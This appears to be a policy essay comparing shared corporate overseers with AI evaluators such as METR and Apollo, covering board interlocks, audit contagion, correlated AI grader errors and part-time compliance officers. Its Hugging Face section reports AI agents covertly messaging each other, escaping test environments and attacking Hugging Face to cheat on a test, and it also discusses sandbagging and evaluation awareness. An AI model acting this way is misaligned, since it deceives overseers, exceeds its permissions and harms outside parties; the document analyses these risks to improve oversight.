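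The doubling rests on few cases. Of the 118 companies, 34 (about 29%) had such a link, compared with 19% of the others. At that 19% rate, about 22 of the 118 would have had one, so the simple difference between the two groups is about 12 companies.

The practice spread most through directors with authority over the accounts. When the shared director sat on the receiving company's audit committee, the additional effect was 1.8 times the effect of having any link to a manipulator. It was 3.6 times that effect when the director chaired the committee, and 2.4 times when the director chaired the whole board. There was no significant additional effect when the shared director was the receiving company's CEO. If AI developers are similar, the chair of a safety committee such as OpenAI's SSC would be particularly well placed to bring in another organisation's standards, whether strict or lax.

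Shared audit committee members may have helped companies adapt to a stricter law. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many American companies stopped using accruals to improve their reported profits and started changing real business decisions instead, for instance by postponing research spending. Dharwadkar, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Audit Committee Interlocks and the Contagion of Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management*, found that links between audit committees helped companies make this switch. This suggests that expert overseers may spread unintended responses to a new rule as well as the intended one.

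### Good practices travel too

Shared directors also spread lawful changes in policy. Many American companies publish forecasts of their next quarter's profits. Cai, Dhaliwal and colleagues found in *Board interlocks and the diffusion of disclosure policy* that companies were more likely to stop publishing these forecasts if they shared a director with a company that had already stopped. The effect was particularly strong when the director had seen the decision turn out well, so directors seem to have judged the policy before passing it on. Stopping may relieve managers of some pressure to chase short-term targets, but investors lose information, so it is not clearly an improvement.

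Chiu and colleagues also report that honest accounting spreads. In their main estimate, each additional board link lowered the odds of manipulation by about 4.5%, after accounting for any link to a manipulator. At that rate, it would take about fifteen ordinary links to offset one link to a manipulator.

This result is much weaker than the one for manipulation. It only just passes a lenient statistical test, and it disappears in the simpler versions of the analysis. Honest accounting is also the norm, so a director learns little from seeing it at a second company. In AI safety, even good developers are still working out what to do, so an overseer who has seen a better method at one laboratory has more to teach the next.

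### Would the companies have acted alike anyway?

Companies that share a director often resemble each other before the director has any influence on them. Two aggressive CEOs may both choose directors who tolerate aggressive accounting, and sometimes they choose the same person. Their companies would then behave alike even if neither learned from the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose half of all companies are aggressive and have a 20% chance of adopting a dubious practice, while the other half are cautious and have a 5% chance. Companies share directors only with their own kind, and the directors have no influence at all. If a company has adopted the practice, there is an 80% chance that it is aggressive, and therefore that a company linked to it is aggressive too. The linked company's chance of adopting the practice is

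0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

If the first company has not adopted the practice, the linked company's chance is about 12%. Companies linked to an adopter are therefore over 40% more likely to adopt the practice than those linked to a non-adopter, even though nobody has passed it on. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size and profitability, but not easily for how aggressive a CEO is.

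Chiu and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in several ways. If companies wanting to manipulate their accounts had recruited tolerant directors, the effect should have been stronger for newly hired directors and for those who arrived from a manipulating company. The effect was not stronger for either group, but there were so few cases that the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

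Chiu and colleagues also used timing to test whether directors pass on practices. If they do, the second company should start a practice after the director has been exposed to it at the first. If the companies are merely alike, the order should not matter. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for whether a company was ever linked to a manipulator in these years. When they allowed for whether the particular director was ever linked to one, the estimated effect was almost as large but no longer statistically significant, so they could not fully separate the influence of what directors had learned from that of their existing traits.

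The published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (2013), reports that the effect remained after controlling for shared auditors and for the permanent traits of companies and directors. It also reports that deliberate irregularities spread more than honest errors. This counts against the idea that shared directors were just careless, since careless directors would let both through. It does less to rule out the possibility that CEOs chose directors because they were compliant.

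Another approach is to look for influences on a director that are unrelated to the company being studied. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry, in *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills*, counted how many of a director's fellow board members also served at companies in other industries that adopted poison pills. A colleague's experience in another industry is unlikely to reflect that company's own need for a pill.

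Johnson and colleagues studied how adopting a poison pill affects a director's career, so they relied on earlier evidence that directors influence one another and did not test it themselves. Their method could still be useful for testing that influence, provided that directors do not end up on the same boards because they already think alike.

Companies can also copy what they read in the news. In *Evidence on Contagion in Management of Earnings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal use timing to separate public imitation from private contact. A company that starts misreporting before any similar company has been exposed probably faces the same pressures or has private knowledge, perhaps through a shared director or a lax auditor. A company that starts after the exposure may be imitating what it has read.

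Kedia and colleagues found that companies started misreporting after another company in the same industry or metropolitan area announced a correction to its accounts, according to the American Accounting Association. Bad practices can therefore spread even without a shared overseer.

The sociologist Mark Mizruchi, who reviewed research on shared directors in 1996, has raised a broader doubt he calls the "So what?" question. Researchers had mapped in detail who sat on whose boards, but had more trouble showing that it mattered. *Networks of corporate power revisited* (2011) partly attributes the decline in such research after the mid-1980s to this weakness. The work on backdating and manipulated accounts answers the question better than the research available to Mizruchi in 1996, because it connects particular links between firms to particular decisions. It makes some influence likely, especially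 for practices that outsiders could not see, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### How safety frameworks spread among AI developers

Most leading AI developers now have a frontier safety framework, a document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. A developer might promise, for example, to put strong protections against misuse and theft in place before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. No developer had published such a framework before September 2023.

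| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's predecessor publishes a general proposal a week later |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks or drafts around the deadline agreed in Seoul |
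| January 2026 | A California law begins to require frameworks from large frontier developers |

Anthropic published before METR, but it credited METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, with originating the approach that inspired its policy and with giving expert help on the tests. This is the clearest case of an outside adviser shaping a framework. Christiano, who then headed ARC Evals' parent organisation, was also one of Anthropic's trustees. His two roles come close to a board interlock, but ARC Evals advised Anthropic directly, so the idea could have reached the company without him.

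How the idea reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind is less clear. Both could have read Anthropic's policy online. Their frameworks also tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities but use their own categories and levels, as one would expect if the companies had adapted a public idea.

Researchers at these companies had also worked on the idea together before anyone published a framework. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide how to train and release them. Shevlane's co-authors included Christiano and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Before its AI summit that November, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies, including how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. OpenAI therefore had several reasons to write a framework by December, and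 the order of events cannot show which mattered most.

Government commitments best explain why the later companies published their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so within weeks of each other, around the February 2025 deadline. If private advice had been the main cause, the timing would probably have been more scattered. Several other companies missed the deadline despite making the same commitment, so a public promise was not always enough.

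METR could still have influenced these companies indirectly. Under the Seoul commitments, developers were to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what they would do if a model reached them, which is close to what ARC Evals and Anthropic had proposed in 2023. METR also published a comparison of existing frameworks, which later companies could use as a guide to what their own should contain. An adviser can therefore affect a company it has never worked with by shaping what governments ask for and what other companies regard as normal.

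Staff moves explain less. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021, before either company had a framework, so they may have taken shared concerns with them but not the framework itself. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, joined Anthropic in May 2024, when both companies already had one. Christiano moved to the US AI Safety Institute just before the Seoul summit, but Britain and South Korea led the agreement reached there.

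When safety frameworks spread between firms, their weaknesses can spread too. In October 2024 Anthropic added a provision allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies feared falling behind less careful rivals, so each could have arrived at the idea independently. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to hold back development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. If OpenAI or Google did the same, competition would be as plausible a cause as imitation.

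Now that California law requires developers to have a framework, having one is little evidence of who influenced whom. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for its signatories to have one. But developers still choose many of their own thresholds and tests, and advisers can influence those choices. If SAFA, the industry's planned standards body, writes common tests, many of these details may become similar across developers whatever METR does.

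Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence than the frameworks do, because they see practices that developers do not publish. Suppose Anthropic had an unusual, unpublished rule for deciding when to stop a training run, and OpenAI adopted the same rule soon after METR began working there. METR's influence would be a much more likely explanation for this than for similarities between two public documents, particularly if developers METR had not visited had not adopted the rule.

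## How a shared evaluator can miss the same danger at every firm

An evaluator that serves several AI developers can spread its mistakes, as well as useful practices, from one to another. If its tests can't detect a certain danger, they will miss it at every developer, creating a common blind spot. Sharing an evaluator makes firms more likely to be exposed to a danger together, even if it doesn't increase the average number exposed.

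### One danger at four firms

Suppose the same danger exists at four firms, and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If each firm has its own evaluator and the four make mistakes independently, an average of 0.8 firms (4 × 0.2) are left exposed. If one evaluator serves all four and makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is still 0.8, but all four firms are exposed 20% of the time and none are the rest of the time.

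The chance of missing the danger at all four firms is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, with separate evaluators and 0.2 with a shared one, which is 125 times as high.

| Firms left exposed | Four independent evaluators | One shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 80% |
| One | 41.0% | 0% |
| Two | 15.4% | 0% |
| Three | 2.6% | 0% |
| All four | 0.16% | 20% |

Which arrangement is safer depends on how the harm would happen. If a failure at any one firm could cause a catastrophe, the shared evaluator is better, because at least one firm is exposed 20% of the time, compared with 59% for separate evaluators. But separate evaluators are much better if they can warn each other, because a shared evaluator that misses the danger has no other evaluator to warn it. At least one of the four separate evaluators finds the danger 99.84% of the time. If that warning always led the other firms to fix the problem,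 the average number of exposed firms would fall from 0.8 to 0.0064.

Four separate evaluators might also be less skilled than one shared evaluator, since experts are scarce. If each missed the danger 67% of the time, the chance of all four missing it would be about 20%, but they would leave an average of 2.7 firms exposed. Splitting up the experts could therefore make an industry-wide failure less likely while protecting each firm less well.

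A shared evaluator won't always repeat its mistakes. A tired researcher may overlook something at one firm and spot it at the next. If all the evaluator's mistakes were like this, the figures would be the same as for four separate evaluators. The extra risk comes from flaws in what it uses at every firm, such as its tests and its assumptions about what could go wrong.

### Two evaluators at one firm

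Two evaluators at the same firm can also share a blind spot. If each has a 20% chance of missing a danger, both will miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but more often if they share a blind spot. Backup equipment has the same problem. A power plant may have two pumps in case one breaks, but both can fail together if they share a design fault or the same crew maintains them badly.

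The beta-factor model is a simple way for engineers to estimate this risk. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause common to both. For two evaluators who each miss a danger with probability *m*, the chance that both miss it is approximately

Joint miss = β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)²

The first part is the chance that a common cause misleads both evaluators, and the second is the chance that they make separate mistakes that coincide. With *m* = 0.2 and β = 0, the result is 0.04. With β = 0.5, it is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, so the second evaluator removes less than half of the risk. With β = 1, the second evaluator does not reduce the risk.

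Replacing the square with a higher power extends the formula to more than two evaluators. The table gives the chance that all of them miss the danger.

| Share of mistakes with a common cause (β) | Two evaluators | Three evaluators | Four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

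When half of the mistakes have a common cause (a β of 0.5), adding a third and fourth evaluator barely helps, because the risk can't fall below 10%. Two evaluators who think more differently, with a β of 0.25, would do better than any number with a β of 0.5.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause misleads every evaluator at once, when a real blind spot might affect two out of three. The model also can't be used to estimate β for AI evaluators, because that value depends on how much their mistakes have in common.

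### Audit failures recur among an auditor's clients

Mistakes cluster in financial auditing. Francis and Michas (2013), in *The contagion effect of low-quality audits*, studied the local offices of audit firms. When an office had a client that misreported its profits, the office's other audits also tended to be of lower quality. The effect lasted up to five years, and other clients were likely to have to correct their accounts during that time. Francis and Michas concluded that some offices have systematic problems, which audit firms do not fix immediately.

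Li, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors*, used Chinese audit reports to follow individual auditors. Auditors who had failed in one audit also did lower-quality work for their other clients, both in the same year and over time. But there was little evidence that their office colleagues who had no failures of their own did worse work.

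These results differ on whether the problem is the office or the individual. American audit firms did not have to name the partner in charge of an audit until 2017, so a single weak partner could have made a whole office look bad in the earlier study. If mistakes mainly follow individuals, METR could reduce the risk by sending different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. That would help less if the mistake were in a test that all of METR's staff use.

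Neither study shows that auditors overlooked the same problem at each client. A careless auditor might miss a false invoice at one company and overvalued stock at another. As with shared directors, lax companies may also choose the same auditor. The studies make it likely that an evaluator's mistakes are linked across clients, but they don't provide a value of β for AI.

### What AI evaluators have in common

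AI evaluators often share software, tests and acquaintances, even when they work for different organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluations, and Apollo Research adopted it in November 2024. Evaluators use Inspect to write and run their own tests, so a fault in how it records a model's answers could affect everyone who uses it. But having many users also makes it more likely that somebody will find the fault.

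Shared tests carry a greater risk. ExploitGym, for example, asks AI agents to break into software through a particular flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible, because it is hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. An evaluator that used these tasks at four developers could underestimate all four models, as could four evaluators using the same test. The mistake would be easy to overlook, because every model would fail the impossible tasks and their ranking would still look right.

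Models can also mislead every evaluator at once. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it and adapt its behaviour. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in real use. Such a model could fool an evaluator with one client as easily as an evaluator with ten.

Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The think tank IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this reasoning. It also warns that competition may push developers towards models without readable reasoning. Evaluators who depend on it would then all lose it at the same time.

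Evaluators also have similar backgrounds. METR's chief executive used to work at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led teams at both. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, which now also assesses OpenAI. People who have worked together may share the same worries and overlook the same dangers. They may also hesitate to publish a conclusion that their friends in the field would find unreasonable. But former employees of a developer have a better idea of where to look for problems.

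In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations asked developers to use several evaluators with differing viewpoints, and to encourage them to report disagreements with each other or with company employees. Two evaluators who always agree may both be right, or they may share a blind spot.

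The signatories also wanted these evaluators to cover a range of risks. But if each risk has only one evaluator, nobody else can catch that evaluator's mistakes. OpenAI's four assessors, for example, mostly have separate tasks. If each had a 20% chance of missing a danger in its own area, the other three, working in other areas, would not reduce that chance.

### AI graders make similar mistakes

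Evaluators also use AI models to examine the behaviour of other AI models. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". Two evaluators who had never met could still overlook the same thing if they gave this work to the same model, or to models that make similar mistakes.

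In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to a second set of about 12,000. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

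Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, because more accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

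This makes AI models unreliable graders. A grader will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders also underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. An evaluator that uses last year's model to grade this year's could therefore underestimate what the new one can do.

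Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that resembles four firms missing the same danger. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none, and if all the firms had used identical rankings, 75% would have. Some of the rejected applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of this agreement was error.

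Models can choose the same wrong answer without being wrong on the same questions unusually often. To compare evaluators, one needs to know how often both fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

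Suppose two graders are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so they would agree in 68% of cases. If they instead agree in 84% of cases, the similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and both are wrong 12% of the time. The beta-factor model gives a similar figure, 11%, when half of the mistakes have a common cause.

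Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They used it to compare nine grader models with 39 models whose answers were graded. The graders judged answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

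In one case, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, answering 51% correctly, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model. Using a grader that is not itself being tested does not remove this kind of bias.

Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers worry that as mistakes become harder to spot, people will rely more on AI to oversee AI, even as the overseers and the models they check make more similar mistakes.

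These experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than reading the transcript of an agent that has worked for days. The models tested are also far behind those of late 2026. Goel and colleagues found that similarity correlated with higher marks, but acknowledge that they did not prove it caused them. Still, an evaluator that replaces one AI grader with another from a different company should not assume that it has an independent second opinion.

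### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, the trouble had begun in May, when agents in separate cybersecurity tests found ways to leave each other messages and help with each other's tasks without OpenAI noticing.

OpenAI discovered part of the problem on 4 July, when the agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. It withdrew the access they had gained, fixed the system and continued training the models. Within days, the agents found another way to communicate. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to help them cheat on a test. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that some recognised this went beyond their task but carried on.

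After the attack, Anthropic investigated its own models and found that several had previously reached the internet and hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. Meta then found that its models had done the same. At least three developers had therefore missed the same kind of danger, and two of them seem to have discovered it only after a failure at OpenAI prompted them to look. Warnings had the same benefit in the four-firm example, although here the warning came from an actual attack.

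Outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, a saved version of the model that they received shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. The first two are that a model can do harm inside the company before release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's controls. Both fit the Hugging Face incident well. The third, evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested), explains little about the incident, since the agents misbehaved during a test.

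Apollo's claim is a little too strong. Tests of a nearly finished model can show that it tends to cheat or overstep its limits, and METR had already reported in May that agents routinely did so on hard tasks, which was a useful warning. But testing one model through an external interface would not have shown that hundreds of agents inside OpenAI could find each other through a shared internal system. Apollo also has a stake because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

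### Whether shared evaluators caused the blind spot

Limits on access explain most of what outside evaluators missed. If each developer had employed a different evaluator but let it test only near-final models, each evaluator would have had almost no chance of seeing what happened inside the developer. In the four-firm example, the probability that an evaluator misses the danger would then be close to 1 instead of 0.2. If it were exactly 1, separate evaluators would be as certain as a shared one to miss the danger at all four firms.

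Evaluators had also pointed out the problem beforehand. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models could be dangerous before their public release. Before the attack came to light, Apollo's post *We need 3rd party training run assessments* called for outsiders to examine how models change during training. It argued that evaluators could concentrate the necessary expertise and use it at several developers, but only if such assessments became normal practice. Evaluators that ask for access and don't get it have a different problem from those that never thought to look.

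By the spring of 2026, METR, a shared evaluator, had begun to study this kind of danger in its *Frontier Risk Report* on rogue deployments. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed METR researchers about the work, called it the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. The report covered February and March, so METR could not have found the messages that OpenAI's agents began to exchange in May.

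METR's record at Anthropic is harder to judge. METR tested the company's monitoring systems in March, and if any of Anthropic's models had already broken out of a test environment by then, the test did not reveal it. The test's narrow scope is enough to explain this, but METR may also have thought more about monitoring than about whether the test environments were secure. If it had emphasized monitoring in the same way at every developer, this would be a real example of a shared evaluator's blind spot.

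OpenAI's employees could examine its internal systems, yet they did not notice the agents' messages for weeks, and the agents found a new way to communicate soon after the company closed the old one. Embedded evaluators could therefore have missed the danger too, because better access helps only if they look in the right place and recognise what they see.

The investigation after the attack was also limited. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May. According to GovAI, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure.

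OpenAI became more open as the investigation went on. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice to clear up questions and provide a more complete set of transcripts. METR thought this made its report much stronger. But a second evaluator working under the same terms would also have had trouble finding anything outside the agreed dates.

As access improves, the choice between shared and separate evaluators matters more. If each evaluator has a 90% chance of missing a danger because it sees so little, four independent evaluators will all miss it 66% of the time, compared with 90% for one shared evaluator that makes the same mistake at every firm. If better access reduces each evaluator's chance of a miss to 20%, the four will all miss the danger 0.16% of the time, compared with 20% for the shared evaluator.

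Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI covers stages that outsiders could not see before, including training and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of this work, so if it misses a serious danger, outsiders should be better able to tell whether OpenAI kept it from the evidence or whether it looked in the wrong place.

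## Risk and compliance officers who work part-time for several firms

A risk or compliance officer works for the company's management and should know what happens there every day, while an evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show it and leaves when the assignment ends. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment one night, a director may hear about it at the next committee meeting, and an evaluator may find it in the records weeks later. The risk officer has to hear about it that night, find out what the agent could reach, and decide whether to call for the training run to stop. If the chief executive refuses, the officer has to go to the board.

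Part-time work makes all of this harder. Suppose an officer serves five firms and spends one fixed day a week at each. If an incident happens on a random working day, the officer's next visit is two working days away on average. The firm can phone, but the officer must still catch up on whatever colleagues have changed since the last visit. It is therefore not enough to have sufficient hours over the year, as in the earlier example of an overseer with four clients, because the officer must also be free when needed.

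Organisations already share compliance officers in European data protection and American investment advice. Hedge funds in the Cayman Islands share directors far more than ordinary companies do.

### Shared data protection officers in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and checks that they follow it. The duty covers public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

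Corporate groups and public bodies can share an officer if each member can easily reach that person, and any organisation can hire an outsider under a service contract. The law sets no maximum number of clients, but it requires each organisation to give the officer enough resources, involve them in data protection matters in good time, and let them report directly to top management. The organisation can't tell the officer how to do the job or punish them for doing it.

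In 2023, 25 data protection authorities examined the work of data protection officers. The European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) draws on answers from 15,108 organisations and 2,382 officers. In more than a third of the answers, one officer served a whole corporate group or several public bodies.

Several authorities worried that external officers had taken on too many clients to give each enough time. They had similar concerns about in-house officers who worked part-time or had other duties, so outsourcing is not the only reason an officer may lack time. The EDPB recommends that, in some cases, organisations with an external officer check how many other clients the officer has. This is sensible because each client is responsible only for its own share of the officer's time and may not know the officer's total workload.

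Even officers with full-time jobs often did other work. Averaged across countries, 35% of organisations and 22% of officers reported that a full-time officer could spend more than 90% of their hours on data protection. The gap between these figures may exist because organisations described themselves too favourably. It could also reflect national differences, since the authorities mostly questioned organisations in some countries and officers in others.

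Private companies seemed to support their officers better than public bodies did. Where authorities surveyed only the private sector, the officer's resources were rated sufficient in an average of 91% of answers, compared with 66% in the public sector. A deputy can respond when the officer is ill or busy elsewhere, but public-sector officers were less likely to have one (36%, compared with 56%).

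The survey did not measure how much harm comes from sharing an officer between organisations. The authorities did not ask about the size of each organisation, and an officer with several clients may have answered only once. The authorities' concern about overstretched external officers came from what they had observed, not from a comparison of shared and dedicated officers.

### Outsourced compliance chiefs in American finance

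Investment advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must appoint a chief compliance officer. Some hire an outsider who does the same job for other firms. In November 2015, the SEC warned about this practice after nearly 20 inspections of firms that used it. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *SEC Exam Staff Shares Observations on Outsourced Chief Compliance Officers*, and a BenefitsPRO news report, *SEC says outsourced CCOs often asleep at the wheel* (2015), describe what the inspectors found.

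| | Where outsourcing worked better | Where it worked worse |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Regular meetings in person with staff | Infrequent visits and limited reviews on site |
| Records | The officer could obtain them independently | Management chose what the officer saw |
| Policies | Written for the particular firm | Copied from standard checklists |
| Workload | Enough resources for each client | Too many clients, especially if they were far apart or in different businesses |

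Control over records is probably the most important of these for AI developers. When managers decided which records the compliance chief could see, the firm's annual review became less reliable. A part-time officer is especially vulnerable because they have fewer chances than someone who is there every day to notice that a file is missing.

Standard questionnaires left out some risks and covered others that did not apply, and officers who knew little about a firm could not tell when its answers were wrong. Using the same questionnaire for several AI developers could likewise lead overseers to miss the same risks at each one.

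Rare visits also weakened the officer's authority. According to BenefitsPRO, compliance chiefs who rarely visited their firms had little prominence there, and the firms often had sloppy procedures for disclosing fees and conflicts of interest. An officer whom the staff hardly know will find it harder to make a chief executive change a decision.

The inspectors examined only firms with outsourced compliance chiefs, so they could not tell whether in-house chiefs did better. Morgan Lewis points out that the same problems can arise in any compliance programme.

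Outsourcing has grown since then. Financial Planning's *More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?* reports that third parties paid nearly 8% of compliance chiefs at SEC-registered firms in 2024. More than 2,500 compliance chiefs across the industry served at least two firms. Over 60 served five or more, and just over a dozen served ten or more.

The SEC does not limit how many firms a compliance officer may serve, and practitioners disagree about how many are manageable. Stacy Sizemore, who was compliance chief for 14 firms, considers six to eight a good number. The consulting firm Confluence allows its staff no more than three, partly because Victoria Olson DeLucia, a director there, doubts that one person can keep up a continual conversation with many firms. Both women work for businesses that sell this service, and neither offers data on how results change as the number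 of firms rises.

Few of the firms served by the busiest compliance chiefs have public records of compliance failures. This is only weak evidence that the firms are well run, because the SEC often deals with problems through private letters after an inspection. Sizemore also thinks clients benefit by learning from each other. If one firm handles the rules on options trading well, Sizemore may introduce it to another that needs help. Competing AI developers would probably be less keen on such introductions.

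### Cayman directors with hundreds of seats

Many hedge funds are registered in the Cayman Islands, where a fund company must have at least two directors. The directors approve matters on which the interests of the fund's manager and investors may differ, such as how to value assets that rarely trade.

In November 2011, the Financial Times reported that at least four people each held 100 or more hedge fund board seats. Hedgeweek gives the highest total in the investigation as 567, while The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau Recommends* (2011) mentions an independent director with 247. If each board met four times a year, 247 seats would mean almost 1,000 meetings a year, or about four every working day. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes a former head of hedge fund research from the investigation, who thought such directors must routinely delegate important duties to junior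 staff.

Clifford, Ellis and Gerken (2015), in *Hedge Fund Boards*, offer a more favourable explanation. Among funds that sought American investors between 2009 and 2013, 119 directors, each with more than 20 seats, held 56% of the seats held by outsiders. A seat paid about $10,000 to $30,000 a year, compared with $227,000 at a typical Fortune 500 company. A director with 20 equally paid seats would lose only 5% of their fees by resigning from one, so they could afford to leave a fund that misbehaved. They would also have a reputation to protect at the other 19.

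Investors seemed to value professional directors. When a fund lost one and did not replace them, investors withdrew 4.6% of its capital that quarter. Directors who had served a fund that later failed were 36% less likely to join another board, which suggests that funds did not simply want people who would approve anything.

But Clifford and colleagues measured hiring, fees and investors' decisions, not whether busy directors caught more problems. Investors may trust a well-known director who barely reads the reports. The researchers also counted a fund as failed when it disappeared from commercial databases, which can happen without a failure of oversight.

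Hedge funds can also share directors unusually easily. Directors have a few similar duties at each fund and get much of their information from outside administrators and auditors. Many work for firms whose directors share staff and systems. A risk officer at an AI developer has to follow experiments that change from week to week, often without an equivalent outside administrator. The number of funds a director can manage is therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers a risk officer can serve.

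### The Weavering case

The collapse of the Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund in 2009 led Cayman courts to define what fund directors must do. The manager, Magnus Peterson, had appointed his younger brother, Stefan Peterson, and his stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, as the fund's only directors, and neither was paid. The case was not about directors holding too many board seats.

The fund's rules allowed no more than 20% of its assets to depend on a single counterparty. By the end of 2007, contracts with a related company that Magnus Peterson controlled made up 61% of the fund's reported assets. That company had no substantial assets of its own, so the contracts were worthless. The fund still used their supposed value to calculate payments to investors who withdrew their money.

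The directors could have discovered this from a quarterly report, which named the related company as the counterparty. Ekstrom was also a director of that company, and Stefan Peterson had been one until 2006. Both believed it was dormant. Their second role had therefore given them the knowledge they needed, but they did not use it because they had not read the report properly.

In August 2011, the Grand Court ordered the two directors to pay $111 million. The judge found that they had rarely held board meetings, had simply signed standard minutes, and had consciously chosen not to do their job.

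The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal overturned the award in February 2015, in *Peterson and Ekstrom v Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Ltd*. According to the headnote, the judges agreed that the directors had breached their duty to supervise. However, the fund's articles protected directors from liability unless their neglect was wilful. The evidence did not prove that the two men knew or even suspected that they were breaching their duty, and negligence, however serious, was not enough.

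*Weavering Litigation* (2015), an account by the law firm Ogier, reports that an appeal to the Privy Council, the Cayman Islands' highest court, was under way that June. In 2019, Cayman courts were still following the Court of Appeal's ruling. A shared risk officer could have similar protection in their contract. If so, the threat of a lawsuit would do little to stop them from taking on more clients than they could serve.

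The first Weavering judgment and the newspaper investigation added to pressure for reform. In early 2013, the Cayman regulator, CIMA, surveyed 179 fund managers, investors, directors and service providers. In its *Cayman Islands Hedge Fund Corporate Governance Survey*, 53% named directors' lack of time as one of the sector's main weaknesses, more than any other problem. Among directors themselves, 63% did. About half of respondents thought a limit on board seats would help, but they disagreed widely about where to set it.

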